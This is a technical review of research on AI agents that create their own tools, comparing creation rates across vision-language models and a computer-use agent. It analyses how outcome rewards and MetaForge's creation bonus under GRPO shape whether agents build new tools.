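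Huang, Ji and colleagues, in *Learning to Select Visual Tools from Experience*, found almost the opposite pattern in agents that could only choose tools. Their system, VisTA, has 23 ready-made tools for charts, geometry and general image analysis. An agent picks some of them, and a separate model answers the question using their output. The prompt gives only a number and a broad type for each tool, with no description of how it works or how good it is.

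On questions about charts, an untrained agent based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B spread its choices fairly evenly over the nine chart tools. GPT-4o picked more tools per question and also showed no clear preference for the ones that worked best. When a small Qwen model answered the questions, its accuracy fell from 76.4% without tools to 73.0% with the tools GPT-4o selected.

Huang's team then trained the Qwen agent with a reward that depended on its final answers with and without the tools. Over 100 training steps, the correlation between how often the agent chose a tool and how well that tool worked alone rose from near zero to over 0.8. The trained agent strongly preferred two tools that convert charts to tables, and its accuracy rose to 79.1%.

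In VisTA, the untrained agents used a wide range of tools, while the trained agent used few. An agent that sticks to a few tools may have failed to explore, or it may have learned which ones work. The untrained agents had little information to guide their choices, so the prompt may partly explain why they spread those choices evenly. VisTA's agents could not create tools, and neither VisTA nor OWLViz measures how often agents create them.

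### Creation counts for ten models

Wei and colleagues measured what agents do when nothing rewards tool creation as part of their evaluation of MetaForge. Their 24,005 test tasks come from 12 image benchmarks and include reading documents, counting objects, answering science questions and writing the HTML for a web page shown in a screenshot. Every model had the same prompt, the same ready-made tools and an action called `create_skill`.

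A model that chose `create_skill` described the tool it wanted in ordinary language, and a separate, much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, planned the tool and wrote the scripts. The number of attempts therefore measures how often a model decided it needed a new tool. Whether an attempt succeeded depended on both the request and the larger model's code.

The creation counts cover two general vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and eight models with additional training in visual reasoning or tool use. None of the ten had training in tool creation. The researchers tested each model with the ten tools that MetaForge had during its own training, and again with eight different ones:

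| Model | Attempts, training-time tools | Registered | Attempts, other tools | Registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision-7B | 9 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34 | 5 | 28 | 5 |
| PixelReasoner-7B | 49 | 25 | 67 | 33 |
| PyVision-Image-7B | 65 | 19 | 32 | 15 |
| VTool-R1-7B | 110 | 27 | 86 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 145 | 66 | 230 | 131 |
| AdaReasoner-7B | 166 | 75 | 200 | 50 |
| TikArt-8B | 291 | 130 | 292 | 161 |
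| ZwZ-8B | 609 | 138 | 44 | 28 |
| DeepEyesV2-7B | 1,286 | 269 | 404 | 114 |

With the training-time tools, the ten models tried to create a tool 2,764 times in about 240,000 runs, or roughly once every 87 tasks. Only 27% of the attempts produced a tool that entered the library. Qwen3-VL-8B requested a tool about once in 700 tasks. DeepEyesV2 requested one about once in 19 tasks, but 935 of its 1,286 attempts failed with errors and another 82 produced duplicates.

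Wei and colleagues describe two patterns in how the library grew during the test. Some models kept creating tools whether or not a suitable one already existed. Others created hardly any, even when the toolset had an obvious gap. According to the researchers, both patterns occur because the models can't tell when a tool is missing.

TikArt-8B created tools it did not need for a question from CLEVR-Math, a benchmark of arithmetic about simple 3D scenes. The task was to count the cylinders left after removing the cyan ones. The agent used all ten of its turns. It created and ran four tools, including a `small-brown-metallic-object-tracker` and a `small-gray-metallic-object-tracker`, although the question was about cyan cylinders. It then got the right answer, 2, by calling a ready-made vision model, and a single call to that model would have been enough.

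Results with the second toolset suggest that the most prolific models responded to need to some extent. This toolset includes Python, the calculation service WolframAlpha and several chart readers, and Wei and colleagues think it leaves fewer gaps. With it, DeepEyesV2's attempts to create tools fell by 69% and ZwZ's by 93%. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attempts rose by 59%, so coverage can't be the only influence. Models may also react to the names and descriptions of the tools they have.

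### How the models spread their calls

The researchers also measured whether each model concentrated its calls on a few tools or spread them over many. If $p_i$ is the share of calls that go to tool $i$, the tool usage entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy of a model's tool calls is 0 when every call goes to one tool, and about 3.3 when the model divides its calls evenly among ten. DeepEyesV2 and PyVision made thousands to tens of thousands of calls per benchmark, with an entropy of around 3.5 to 4.0. The ten training-time tools alone can produce an entropy of at most about 3.3, so some calls must also have gone to created tools or to the actions for creating and running them.

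PyVision shows that a model can use tools heavily without creating many. It took about five turns per task, more than any other model for which Wei and colleagues report turns, yet requested a new tool only 65 times. Over 41,000 of its calls failed, often because it gave a tool invalid parameters. DeepEyesV2 tried 7,610 times to run scripts that didn't exist inside the tools it had created. Models that struggle this much with the tool interface are unlikely to judge well when to create a new tool.

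At the other extreme, R1-Onevision made only 231 tool calls in the whole test with the training-time tools, and more than half of them failed. It answered almost everything directly, so its few attempts to create tools (9) reflect a general avoidance of tools. TikArt and ZwZ concentrated their calls on very few tools on some familiar benchmarks (entropy of 0.1 to 0.5), but spread them much more widely on the web-page and mathematics tasks.

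The training-time toolset itself is weighted towards OCR and VQA. Three of its ten tools are Qwen models that answer questions about images, two are OCR programs, and one extracts text and layout from documents. The other four locate objects, mark out regions, edit images and perform basic image operations. A model that chose tools at random would therefore make more than half of its calls to the first six.

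### Scripts saved by a frontier model

In *CUAWright*, an agent operates a computer by typing commands in a terminal. To click or type in ordinary programs, it must run a command that moves the mouse or presses a key. It can also write a script, save it in its workspace and run it again later. Lu and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and three universities, tested this design on 105 of the 108 public tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long tasks on a virtual desktop. They allowed at most 300 steps per task.

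GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one executable file in 89 of the tasks (84.8%). It saved 776 files across those tasks, an average of nearly nine per task. Of these files, 192 (24.7%) appeared in at least two separate commands, which the researchers count as reuse. The scripts mostly inspected files and extracted information, automated programs, built or edited documents, or checked the results.

In one task, the agent had to file a reimbursement claim for a conference trip and a talk. The receipts were in an email account, and the agent could check the charges against a bank account. Instead of clicking through both websites for every item, it wrote an 18-line script that opens an email by its subject and a 12-line script that searches the bank's transactions. It ran the two scripts 13 times in total. A simplified version of the second one, assuming a helper module that operates the bank's page,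 could look like this:

```python
import sys
from bank_page import search_transactions

for row in search_transactions(sys.argv[1]):
    print(row)
```

The agent runs the script by typing its name and a search term, such as the name of an airline. The search term is a parameter, so the script works for any charge. The script has no schema, but the agent doesn't need one while it can still remember or reread the code.

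In another task, the agent had to find and fix the cause of an abnormally high cloud-computing bill. It wrote a 37-line script that finds a button or link on a web page by name and clicks it, then ran the script 15 more times with different arguments. This run seems to come from the older GPT-5.5, because the researchers illustrate it with a screenshot from "the GPT-5.6 run of the same task". If so, more than one model writes and reuses its own scripts, although the researchers report counts only for GPT-5.6 Sol.

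All of this reuse happened within single tasks. Each task ran in its own virtual machine, so a script for searching bank transactions was no use to the agent in the next task. DynaSaur's library, by contrast, lasts from one task to the next.

### Why the counts differ so much

Per task, GPT-5.6 Sol saved about 140 times as many scripts as DeepEyesV2 requested tools. But most of the image tasks were over in one to three turns, while the median run on OSWorld 2.0 took 101. The next table divides the counts by the approximate number of turns:

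| | Qwen3-VL-8B | DeepEyesV2 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers counted | 34 requests | 1,286 requests | 776 saved files |
| Per 100 tasks | 0.14 | 5.4 | 739 |
| Turns per task | 1.46 (mean) | 3.01 (mean) | 101 (median) |
| Per 1,000 turns | 1 | 18 | about 73 |

Per turn, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepEyesV2 shrinks from about 140-fold to about fourfold, though the fourfold figure is a rough estimate because it treats the median as the mean. Longer tasks also give an agent more practical reason to build tools. A script for opening emails saves a lot of work if a task involves a dozen emails, but a single question about a photograph gives the agent little reason to build anything.

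The definition of a tool accounts for much of the remaining gap. Lu and colleagues counted any saved code or similar file, including 584 that the agent never ran in a second command. Writing such a file is closer to running one-off code than to creating a tool. If only the 192 reused files count, GPT-5.6 Sol created about 18 tools per 1,000 turns, the same rate at which DeepEyesV2 requested them. Even 192 may be too high, because a script that crashed and was run again after a correction would also count as reused.

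This doesn't make the two models equally good at creating tools. Only about a fifth of DeepEyesV2's requests led to a registered tool, and many of its later calls went to scripts that didn't exist. The examples in *CUAWright* are scripts that worked and saved the agent a lot of clicking. However, MetaForge's tools had to pass an automatic check, and *CUAWright* has no such check, so the share of its 776 files that worked is unknown.

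The two setups also differ in how easy they make tool creation. In *CUAWright*, every action is a terminal command, and saving a script is an ordinary use of a terminal. In MetaForge, creating a tool is a special action, and the agent can instead use one of ten ready-made tools or answer at once.

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) offers indirect evidence that ready-made tools discourage agents from looking for other ways to solve a task. The researchers placed complete solutions in the environments of agents fixing software bugs. When the agents had a file-editing tool as well as a terminal, they fixed more bugs but were less likely to use a solution they had come across. Even with only a terminal, a high reasoning setting and an instruction to investigate, they ignored the solutions in most trials. The experiment studied whether agents notice something useful, not whether they build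 it, but both require an agent to depart from its usual routine.

Model strength probably also matters, but we can't tell how much from these experiments because the model and the setup change together. GPT-5.6 Sol is a frontier model running at its highest reasoning setting, while the ten models in the MetaForge table have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same image tasks with the same `create_skill` action. They report accuracy for these models but not creation counts, which would have been the most useful comparison with *CUAWright*.

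It is also unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its scripts unasked. Lu and colleagues call the behaviour emergent, meaning that nobody designed it in. They print the prompt for an experiment that barred the agent from changing files directly, but they do not print the normal prompt, which may have suggested writing scripts. How OpenAI trained the model is also unknown. Rewarding a model for finishing long programming tasks may reinforce the habit of writing helper scripts, even if nothing rewards the scripts themselves.

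### When not creating a tool is a mistake

A low creation count is a failure only if the agent does nothing when its existing tools can't do the task. If OCR reads the text that a question asks about, creating another tool would only take extra time. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 89.8% of the document questions correctly, so it had few reasons to request anything. Even MetaForge's trained model mostly called ready-made vision and OCR models on 11 of the 12 benchmarks.

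According to Wei and colleagues, the clearest gap in the training-time toolset is on WebSight, the benchmark in which the model turns a screenshot into HTML. None of the ten tools is designed for that. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 51.15% on WebSight's 2,000 tasks, so it failed about 977 of them. It requested a new tool only 34 times across all 12 benchmarks. Even if all 34 requests came on WebSight tasks it failed, it made no request on at least 96% of those failures.

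One published example uses a screenshot of a technology company's website. Qwen3-VL-8B, TikArt-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each called a ready-made vision model to get the HTML, but it returned only a vague description of a header, a main area and a footer. All three agents then wrote the page themselves without creating a tool, and none of their versions matched the original.

In a second example, a healthcare website, all three noticed the gap and created a tool, but the tools didn't help. Two of them printed a sentence announcing that they had generated HTML, without any HTML, and Claude's ran for 120 seconds without producing anything. (Such failures were rare for Claude, which scored 97.49% on WebSight overall. The researchers chose both examples to show cases in which only MetaForge succeeded.)

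It is less clear that creating a tool was the right response to this gap. GPT-5.4 scored 97.95% on WebSight with the same ready-made tools, and a strong vision-language model can write HTML from a screenshot without help. In the healthcare example, even MetaForge's trained model created a tool that returned only a generic page stating the image's dimensions. The model rejected that page as useless and wrote its own, which the evaluation marked correct. Some of Qwen3-VL-8B's 977 failures may therefore reflect weak HTML writing more than a missing tool.

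Whether a model needs a tool depends partly on how capable the model is, as *ToolVision* (2026) points out. A hard question doesn't prove that a tool is needed, since the model may be unable to answer it even with tools. *ToolVision* therefore has a model attempt each question several times with tools available, and treats tools as necessary only if most of the correct answers come from attempts that used them. Researchers could test for tool gaps similarly by running the same tasks with and without the option to create a tool. This would help show whether an agent that made no tool missed an opportunity or was right not to make one.

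Another approach is to design a task in which a new tool is certain to help. *Lomekwi* (2026) does this with a game in which an agent has to open a vault. The agent can gather ingredients, discover the recipe for a tool and use that tool, or it can work slowly by hand. In a second test, the agent gets a long-division problem and all the parts of a calculator, and only has to recognise what it could make from them. Both tests limit the agent's actions or text, so working by hand is possible but risky.

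In the vault game, some models spent their entire budget working by hand, while others used their actions to discover the tool. This is stronger evidence of inaction than the WebSight results, because the researchers built the useful tool into the task. But the game is less like ordinary tool creation, since the agent finds an existing recipe instead of designing a function.

An agent can use its tools sensibly and still lack something it needs. One OWLViz question shows a plot of land for sale and asks for the name of the shop across the street. DynaSaur read the text in the photograph, searched the web and found the right address, but wrongly answered "Starbucks Coffee". Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the agent lacked something like a map with street-level pictures. It could have written code to request such pictures from an online service, but it couldn't have created the pictures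 themselves.

Training a model to give correct answers doesn't necessarily make it explore its tools more. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for accuracy often skipped its tools and guessed from the original picture. Sometimes it zoomed in once, with no real effect on its answer. *ToolVision* makes the more general claim that rewards based only on the outcome suppress the exploration of tools.

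## Why rewarding only correct answers favours the tools already there

Training with an outcome reward tends to strengthen the use of existing tools, even though the reward doesn't penalise new ones. This happens because the agent tries existing tools far more often, and each attempt is more likely to work.

### How a rare action stays rare

Training can only reinforce what the model samples. If none of the eight rollouts for a task creates a tool, the update has no example of tool creation to strengthen, even if a new tool would have been the best solution.

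Most untrained models rarely try to create tools, and their first attempts tend to fail. Wei and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B, which they later trained as MetaForge, on 24,005 tasks. It made 34 requests to create a tool, of which 26 ended in errors, 3 produced duplicates and 5 produced working tools. A failed attempt uses up some of the agent's ten turns. If the agent then answers wrongly while other rollouts succeed, training makes everything in that rollout less likely, including the decision to create a tool.

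Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, call a similar process a "learning trap". They gave a model ready-made operations for zooming into pictures and selecting frames from videos. The model used these clumsily at first, which led to wrong answers more often than reasoning in text did, and many training questions didn't require them. Under standard reinforcement learning, the model learned to avoid the operations before it became any good at them.

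Finally, an existing tool often earns the same reward sooner. A correct rollout that uses OCR and a correct rollout that creates a tool get equal outcome rewards, but this tie still favours OCR. Suppose, as a simplification, that the agent has a preference score for each strategy and picks strategy $i$ with probability $p_i$. If the strategy's average reward is $r_i$ and the average over all strategies is $\bar r$, basic policy-gradient training changes its score in proportion to

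$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

If using OCR and creating a tool are equally successful and better than average, but the agent uses OCR 1,000 times as often, the score for OCR rises 1,000 times as fast. The gap between their scores widens even though their rewards are equal. A language model has no separate score for each strategy, so the real effect is messier. MetaForge's training also rewards correct rollouts for being fast, which puts tool creation at a disadvantage even when both strategies are equally successful.

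### How many created tools a training run would contain

A rough calculation illustrates how little a model might have to learn from. MetaForge's training went through 9,500 questions three times, which makes 28,500 groups of eight rollouts. If untrained Qwen3-VL-8B created working tools at the same rate as in the test, the chance that a group contained at least one would be

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{5}{24{,}005}\right)^{8} \approx 0.0017$$

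or about 0.17%. That is roughly 47 groups in the whole run. The run had 223 updates, so a group with a working new tool would turn up about once in every five updates, among more than 600 groups without one.

Only some of the 47 groups would encourage tool creation. The rollout with the new tool gets a positive advantage only if its answer is right and at least one other answer in the group is wrong. If every rollout had a 73.8% chance of being right, which was Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy in the test, this would happen in about 31 of the 47 groups. The real number would probably be lower, because models tend to get easy questions right every time and hard ones wrong every time. Even when the rollout is rewarded, the tool may not have contributed to the right answer.

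The calculation assumes that the test rate holds in training and that rollouts are independent. The rate in training could well be lower, because the training data leaves out WebSight, the benchmark with the clearest tool gap. If requests cluster on a few questions, the same number of tools would fall into fewer groups. But a few early successes could make tool creation more common as training goes on. A count of 5 is also so small that chance could easily have halved or doubled it.

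The result depends heavily on the model. DeepEyesV2 registered 269 tools in the same test, and the same calculation gives 8.6% of groups, or about 2,460. For a model like that, the high failure rate is a bigger problem than scarcity.

No published experiment tests the estimate directly. Wei and colleagues trained a version of MetaForge without the creation reward, but they report only its accuracy, not how many tools it created.

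### The benefit of a saved tool comes too late

An outcome reward also ignores the main reason for saving a tool, which is that it may help with later tasks. Suppose an agent scheduling meetings is right 90% of the time when it compares the calendars in text. Writing the `common_slots` function lowers this to 85% on the first task, because the new code may have a bug, but reusing the saved function raises it to 98% on each of the next ten. Over all eleven tasks, the agent would average 10.65 right answers with the function and 9.9 without it.

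The reward for the first task reflects only the drop from 90% to 85%, so rollouts that didn't write the function earn more reward on average.

Keeping the library throughout training doesn't solve this. If all eight rollouts for a later task use the saved function, their rewards rise together, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the shared increase cancels out. If only some of them use it, training reinforces using the function. In both cases, the rollout that wrote the function gets no credit because it was in an earlier group.

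A reward that ignores later tasks leaves out more of a tool's value when tasks often resemble each other. DynaSaur's agent seldom reused its functions on GAIA, where the questions vary widely, so such a reward would have left out little there. It would leave out much more for an office assistant that schedules meetings every day.

### Does reinforcement learning teach new behaviour?

The sampling argument would matter less if reinforcement learning often produced behaviour that the original model never showed. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right.

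*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics benchmarks. The trained models do better when given few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtake them when given tens or hundreds. Training had mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, but notes that some researchers expect the pattern only in areas the original model already knew well.

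*ToolVision* applies this view to tools, saying that reinforcement learning can discover new behaviour in principle but in practice "primarily sharpens" behaviour that earlier training on examples has made likely. The paper uses this claim as a premise for its method and doesn't test it separately.

The most relevant evidence against the view comes from *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to use a search tool, rewarding only right answers. They gave the agent 64 attempts at each of 100 test questions that needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. After training, it solved 5 questions that the original model never solved, and failed 1 that the original had solved.

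Those numbers are small. On 100 mathematics problems, which the training didn't cover, the agent gained 3 and lost 3, so a few changes in each direction can happen by chance. But it also gained 5 and lost 1 on questions that needed two separate searches, and 10 gains against 2 losses are harder to attribute to chance.

So an outcome reward probably can increase the range of problems an agent solves. However, Zhai and colleagues explain the gains as a shift towards strategies the original model already had, and they attribute most of the improvement to how the agent used the text it found. This is compatible with the sampling argument. Even if an agent that sometimes makes two searches can learn to use them better, an agent that almost never writes a tool may not start doing so.

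### Tool calls under an outcome reward

A model trained with an outcome reward can stop using even ready-made tools. In *ToolVision*, the model calls its tools by writing short Python programs, so each call can fail in much the same way as a newly written tool. Without a specific reward for successful tool use, tool calls fell to zero during training while the total reward kept rising.

*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces ToolsRL, compares tool use across six earlier systems. Five of them averaged between 0.3 and 1.0 tool calls per question during training. VTool-R1, which the paper gives as an example of a system with only an outcome reward, had the lowest average.

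The comparison is weaker evidence than the collapse in *ToolVision*, because the systems have different tools and some were rewarded for using them. Pixel Reasoner received a bonus for tool use and still averaged only 0.8 calls. A low average can also be sensible if one zoom is enough to answer the question. Mini-o3, which learned from demonstrations before reinforcement learning, was the exception to the low averages, with 5.5 calls.

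### Tools added after training

A tool that an agent creates is new to its toolset, so it matters whether agents use tools they didn't have in training. Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ToolAnchor* with Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent trained to research questions with five tools, including web search and a Python interpreter. They added three tools for working with images and gave the agent 100 questions about pictures. They also tested two general models with the same tools. One of these, Qwen3-30B, is the same size as Tongyi and belongs to the model family Tongyi was built from.

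| Average calls per question | Tongyi DeepResearch | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 24.18 | 5.14 | 7.50 |
| Opening web pages | 9.62 | 2.72 | 4.42 |
| New: describing an image | 1.84 | 2.37 | 1.88 |
| New: locating an object | 0.37 | 1.68 | 1.43 |
| New: searching with part of an image | 0.78 | 1.02 | 1.69 |
| New tools as a share of all calls | 8% | 38% | 26% |

Tongyi described images about as often as Gemini did, but used the other two new tools much less. Liu and colleagues call this "behavioral inertia". In one example, the agent had to identify a video-game character in a green hood. It located the character and searched for matching pictures, but dismissed the results as generic and went back to searching the web for phrases like "green hood".

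Some failures came from single decisions. The researchers took 100 failed attempts at picture questions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro replace one step in each. Tongyi succeeded in 23% of cases when it continued from the revised step, compared with 11% when it continued from its own. The agent could evidently use a better step that it hadn't chosen itself.

The inertia was only partial, because the outcome reward still improved the agent's results with its new tools. On the full set of 500 picture questions, Tongyi scored 16.6% with the new tools and no further training, compared with a published 7.5% without them. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward raised the score to 21.6%. The score reached 28.8% when Tongyi first trained on examples of good decisions, taken from the teacher models' revised steps that had led it to a right answer, and then went through the same kind of reinforcement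 learning.

MetaForge adapted more easily when Wei and colleagues gave it eight unfamiliar tools. Its share of successful tool calls rose slightly, from 96.6% to 98.2%. But the new tools replaced the old ones, so the agent had no familiar tools to fall back on. A created tool, like Tongyi's image tools, instead joins a set that the agent already knows how to use.

### When an outcome reward does reinforce tool creation

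An outcome reward works in favour of a new tool if the agent can't succeed without one and sometimes manages to create it. The spreadsheet map in DynaSaur's evaluation is a task of this kind, because the ready-made file reader discarded the colours that the agent needed. If $m$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group are right, and the reward is simply 1 or 0, each right rollout has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{G-m}{m}}$$

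In a group of eight rollouts, GRPO gives a successful rollout an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one to succeed, +0.38 if seven succeed and 0 if all do. GRPO therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly. If a new tool is the only way to succeed, this reinforces tool creation.

The agent still has to create the tool at least once. If it creates a working tool in 0.02% of rollouts, only about one group in 600 contains an example. That share rises to one group in 13 at 1%, one in three at 5%, and more than four in five at 20%.

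*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that task design can change what a fixed reward teaches, although it covers visual search rather than tool creation. The researchers showed a 7-billion-parameter model pictures of labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point, so the model had to find the point before it could read the answer. With rewards only for correctness and format, its accuracy on new, more crowded pictures rose from 42.5% to 87.5%.

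The gain depended on the model having to search. When Ye and colleagues added a caption that revealed the answer to each training question, the gain shrank by nearly two thirds, though the pictures and the reward were the same. Training on blank grey images produced essentially no gain. A ready-made tool that solves the task could have a similar effect to the caption, since it lets the agent earn the reward without practising the harder skill.

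But the model in this experiment could already find the right point in over 40% of cases, so training had plenty of successes to reinforce. By contrast, Qwen3-VL-8B created a working tool in about one task in 4,800. The experiment supports the idea that necessity helps, but it provides little evidence on whether necessity is enough when the behaviour is that rare.

ToolsRL offers more direct evidence about tool use. Its first training stage rewards the model only for using tools correctly, such as by zooming in on the right object. The second stage rewards answers and format but not tool use, yet the model usually kept calling its tools, and called them more often as training went on. On rotated and mirrored documents, it scored 77.3, against 62.6 for a model trained on the answer reward alone. An outcome reward can therefore sustain tool use in a model that already uses its tools well.

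### Making tool creation more common

Training on demonstrations is the most direct way to make a model create tools more often, but the demonstrations have to suit the model's abilities. In *ToolVision*, a model that copied a stronger model's tool use fell from 77.5% to 59.7% on V\*, a benchmark of small details in large pictures. It had learned to crop pictures by guessing coordinates, as the stronger model did, but couldn't see well enough to guess accurately. When it trained instead on demonstrations that the researchers had checked for usefulness to smaller models, it scored 77.0%. A small model that copied a stronger model's tool-writing could similarly attempt code that it can't write reliably.

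Training a model on demonstrations doesn't guarantee that it will keep using the tools it was shown. Su and colleagues trained their model on 7,500 examples first, but during reinforcement learning it still learned to avoid the visual operations until they added a bonus for using them.

Stronger base models should help too, because they are likely to try to make tools more often and fail less. GPT-5.6 Sol saved scripts in most of its long computer tasks, so a training run with a similar model would have plenty of examples. But a stronger model also solves more tasks without a new tool, so the training tasks would have to be harder too.

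Creating a tool is more worthwhile when the existing ones can't handle the task. MetaForge's training questions cover documents, photographs, text in images, tables, captions and maps, and its OCR and VQA tools can handle much of that. Researchers could select more suitable tasks by using the test in *ToolVision* for whether a task needs tools. Of the 24,921 questions in the final training set, 8,460 showed a clear benefit from tools.

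The same test would hardly work for tool creation if Qwen3-VL-8B were left to create tools at its natural rate, because its eight attempts per question with tools available would almost never include a working new tool. Researchers could instead instruct the model to create a tool during these attempts, or remove a ready-made tool that the task requires.

Training on chains of related tasks lets the reward include a tool's delayed benefit. SAGE, another system for training agents, uses such chains so that a tool written for one task can help with the next. If the scheduling agent's reward covered all eleven meetings, writing `common_slots` would gain it 0.75 correct answers on average, whereas a reward covering only the first meeting reflects a loss of 0.05.

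## Adding a reward for creating tools

Researchers can reward tool creation directly if an outcome reward rarely strengthens it. MetaForge adds a bonus when the agent creates or reuses a tool and answers correctly. Another system, SEARL, rewards the agent for every new tool in a valid format, whether or not the answer is right. Agents trained with either system scored well overall, but the experiments don't make clear how much of the improvement came from the tools they created.

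### How MetaForge makes a tool

When MetaForge's agent chooses `create_skill`, it writes only a short description of the new tool. On one WebSight task, it described a tool that would produce HTML from the visual layout of a screenshot.

The larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then makes the tool in two stages. In the planning stage, it receives the request and a list of existing tools, then specifies the new tool's name, description, parameters and required scripts without writing any code. The prompt prohibits tools that largely duplicate existing ones. In the second stage, the model writes each script separately, following the request and the plan. The finished tool consists of a plain-language description, a schema and one or more Python scripts.

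Training changes only the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, so the agent can learn when to request a tool and how to describe it, but not how to program one. SMITH, by contrast, trains a single model to do both. The large model is also one of the ten ready-made tools, so the agent can send it a question directly instead of asking it to write a program.

MetaForge rejects the tool if a script fails to run or if the judge model finds that the tool doesn't match the request.

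Two published examples passed these checks even though the tool didn't supply the answer. For the technology company's website, the trained agent created a tool and called it, but the script stopped because the agent hadn't supplied input and output files. The agent then wrote the HTML itself, and the evaluation marked it correct. The healthcare tool that returned only a generic page also passed, although the prompt for writing scripts forbids placeholder output. Wei and colleagues present both as examples of effective tool creation.

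MetaForge puts the descriptions of all its tools into the agent's prompt, so it limits the pool of created tools to 50. After each training step, a judge model groups new tools that do the same job and keeps the best of each group. If the pool would then exceed 50, MetaForge first keeps the existing tools whose number of uses is at least

$$\delta = Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

where a quarter of the existing tools have fewer uses than $Q_1$ and a quarter have more than $Q_3$. New tools fill the remaining places, starting with the kinds that the agent requested most often.

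Statisticians use this threshold to identify outliers, so it protects only tools that are used unusually often. If the agent had used one tool once, another twice and so on up to 50 times, the threshold would be about 75 and no tool would reach it. A moderately useful tool can therefore lose its place to a new one that the agent has not yet used on a second task. Replacing tools this way keeps the prompt short but makes the pool a poor long-term store.

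### The four rewards

Wei and colleagues train the agent with GRPO on the sum of four rewards:

$$R = r_{\text{answer}} + r_{\text{speed}} + r_{\text{create}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

The paper calls the answer reward the "retrieve/adapt reward", but it is an ordinary outcome reward of 1 or 0 and doesn't depend on how the agent chose or used its tools.

The speed reward compares the correct rollouts for the same task. If $\ell$ is the total time that a correct rollout spent on tool calls, and $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest such times in the group, then

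$$r_{\text{speed}} = \frac{L_{\max} - \ell}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

The fastest correct rollout gets a speed reward of 1 and the slowest gets 0. If all correct rollouts take equally long, or only one rollout is correct, the speed reward is 0. Wrong rollouts also get 0, so the agent can't gain anything by giving a quick wrong answer.

The creation reward is

$$r_{\text{create}} = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \frac{\mathbf{1}[\text{created}] + \mathbf{1}[\text{reused}]}{2}$$

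The bonus is 0.5 for creating a tool and 0.5 for calling one, where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Creating five tools gives the same bonus as creating one.

Finally, the format reward is 0.2 if the agent's output follows the required structure, such as the syntax for tool calls, and −0.2 if it doesn't.

It is unclear whether the first call to a new tool counts as reuse. Wei and colleagues describe the reward as covering "previously registered" tools, which suggests the tool should come from an earlier task. But MetaForge registers a new tool before the agent's next turn, so an immediate call would also count under the formula. If so, an agent can earn the whole bonus within one task and has no special reason to make a tool that will be useful in later tasks.

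### Where the bonus can change the agent

Wei and colleagues don't calculate how these rewards interact. The following calculation applies their formulas to two invented groups of eight rollouts, all correctly formatted.

In the first group, an existing tool can do the task quickly. One rollout creates a new tool and answers correctly, but takes longer than the other correct rollouts. Five use the existing tool and answer correctly, all equally fast. Two give wrong answers.

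| Rollouts | Reward without bonus | Advantage | Reward with bonus of 0.5 | Advantage | Reward if first call counts as reuse | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 creates a tool, correct | 1.2 | −0.44 | 1.7 | +0.07 | 2.2 | +0.58 |
| 5 use the existing tool, correct | 2.2 | +0.73 | 2.2 | +0.67 | 2.2 | +0.58 |
| 2 wrong | 0.2 | −1.60 | 0.2 | −1.70 | 0.2 | −1.73 |

Without the creation reward, training would discourage the rollout that created a tool, even though its answer was right. The bonus of 0.5 raises that rollout's total reward to 1.7, which is just enough to make its advantage positive. The rollouts that used the existing tool still get 2.2, and training reinforces each of them about nine times as much as the one that created a tool.

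If the new tool's first call counts as reuse, both strategies get 2.2. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that GRPO can't distinguish between combinations of rewards with the same total. Training would therefore strengthen the fast rollouts and the slow creative one equally.

With a bonus of 0.5, a rollout that creates a tool earns more than one that uses the fastest existing tool only if its speed reward is above 0.5. If the correct rollouts spend between 2 and 22 seconds on tools, the one that creates a tool has to take less than 12 seconds. This is difficult when a model with 235 billion parameters must first write a plan and at least one script.

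On easier tasks, the bonus may have no effect. If all eight rollouts are correct, and the only one that creates a tool is also the slowest, its advantage is −2.65 with or without a bonus of 0.5, because GRPO's normalisation removes the size of the gap when a group has only two different rewards. The penalty disappears only if the full bonus of 1 makes all eight rewards equal.

In the second group, no existing tool is good enough, and only the rollout that creates a tool succeeds:

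| Rollouts | Reward without bonus | Advantage | Reward with bonus of 0.5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 creates a tool, correct | 1.2 | +2.65 | 1.7 | +2.65 |
| 7 wrong | 0.2 | −0.38 | 0.2 | −0.38 |

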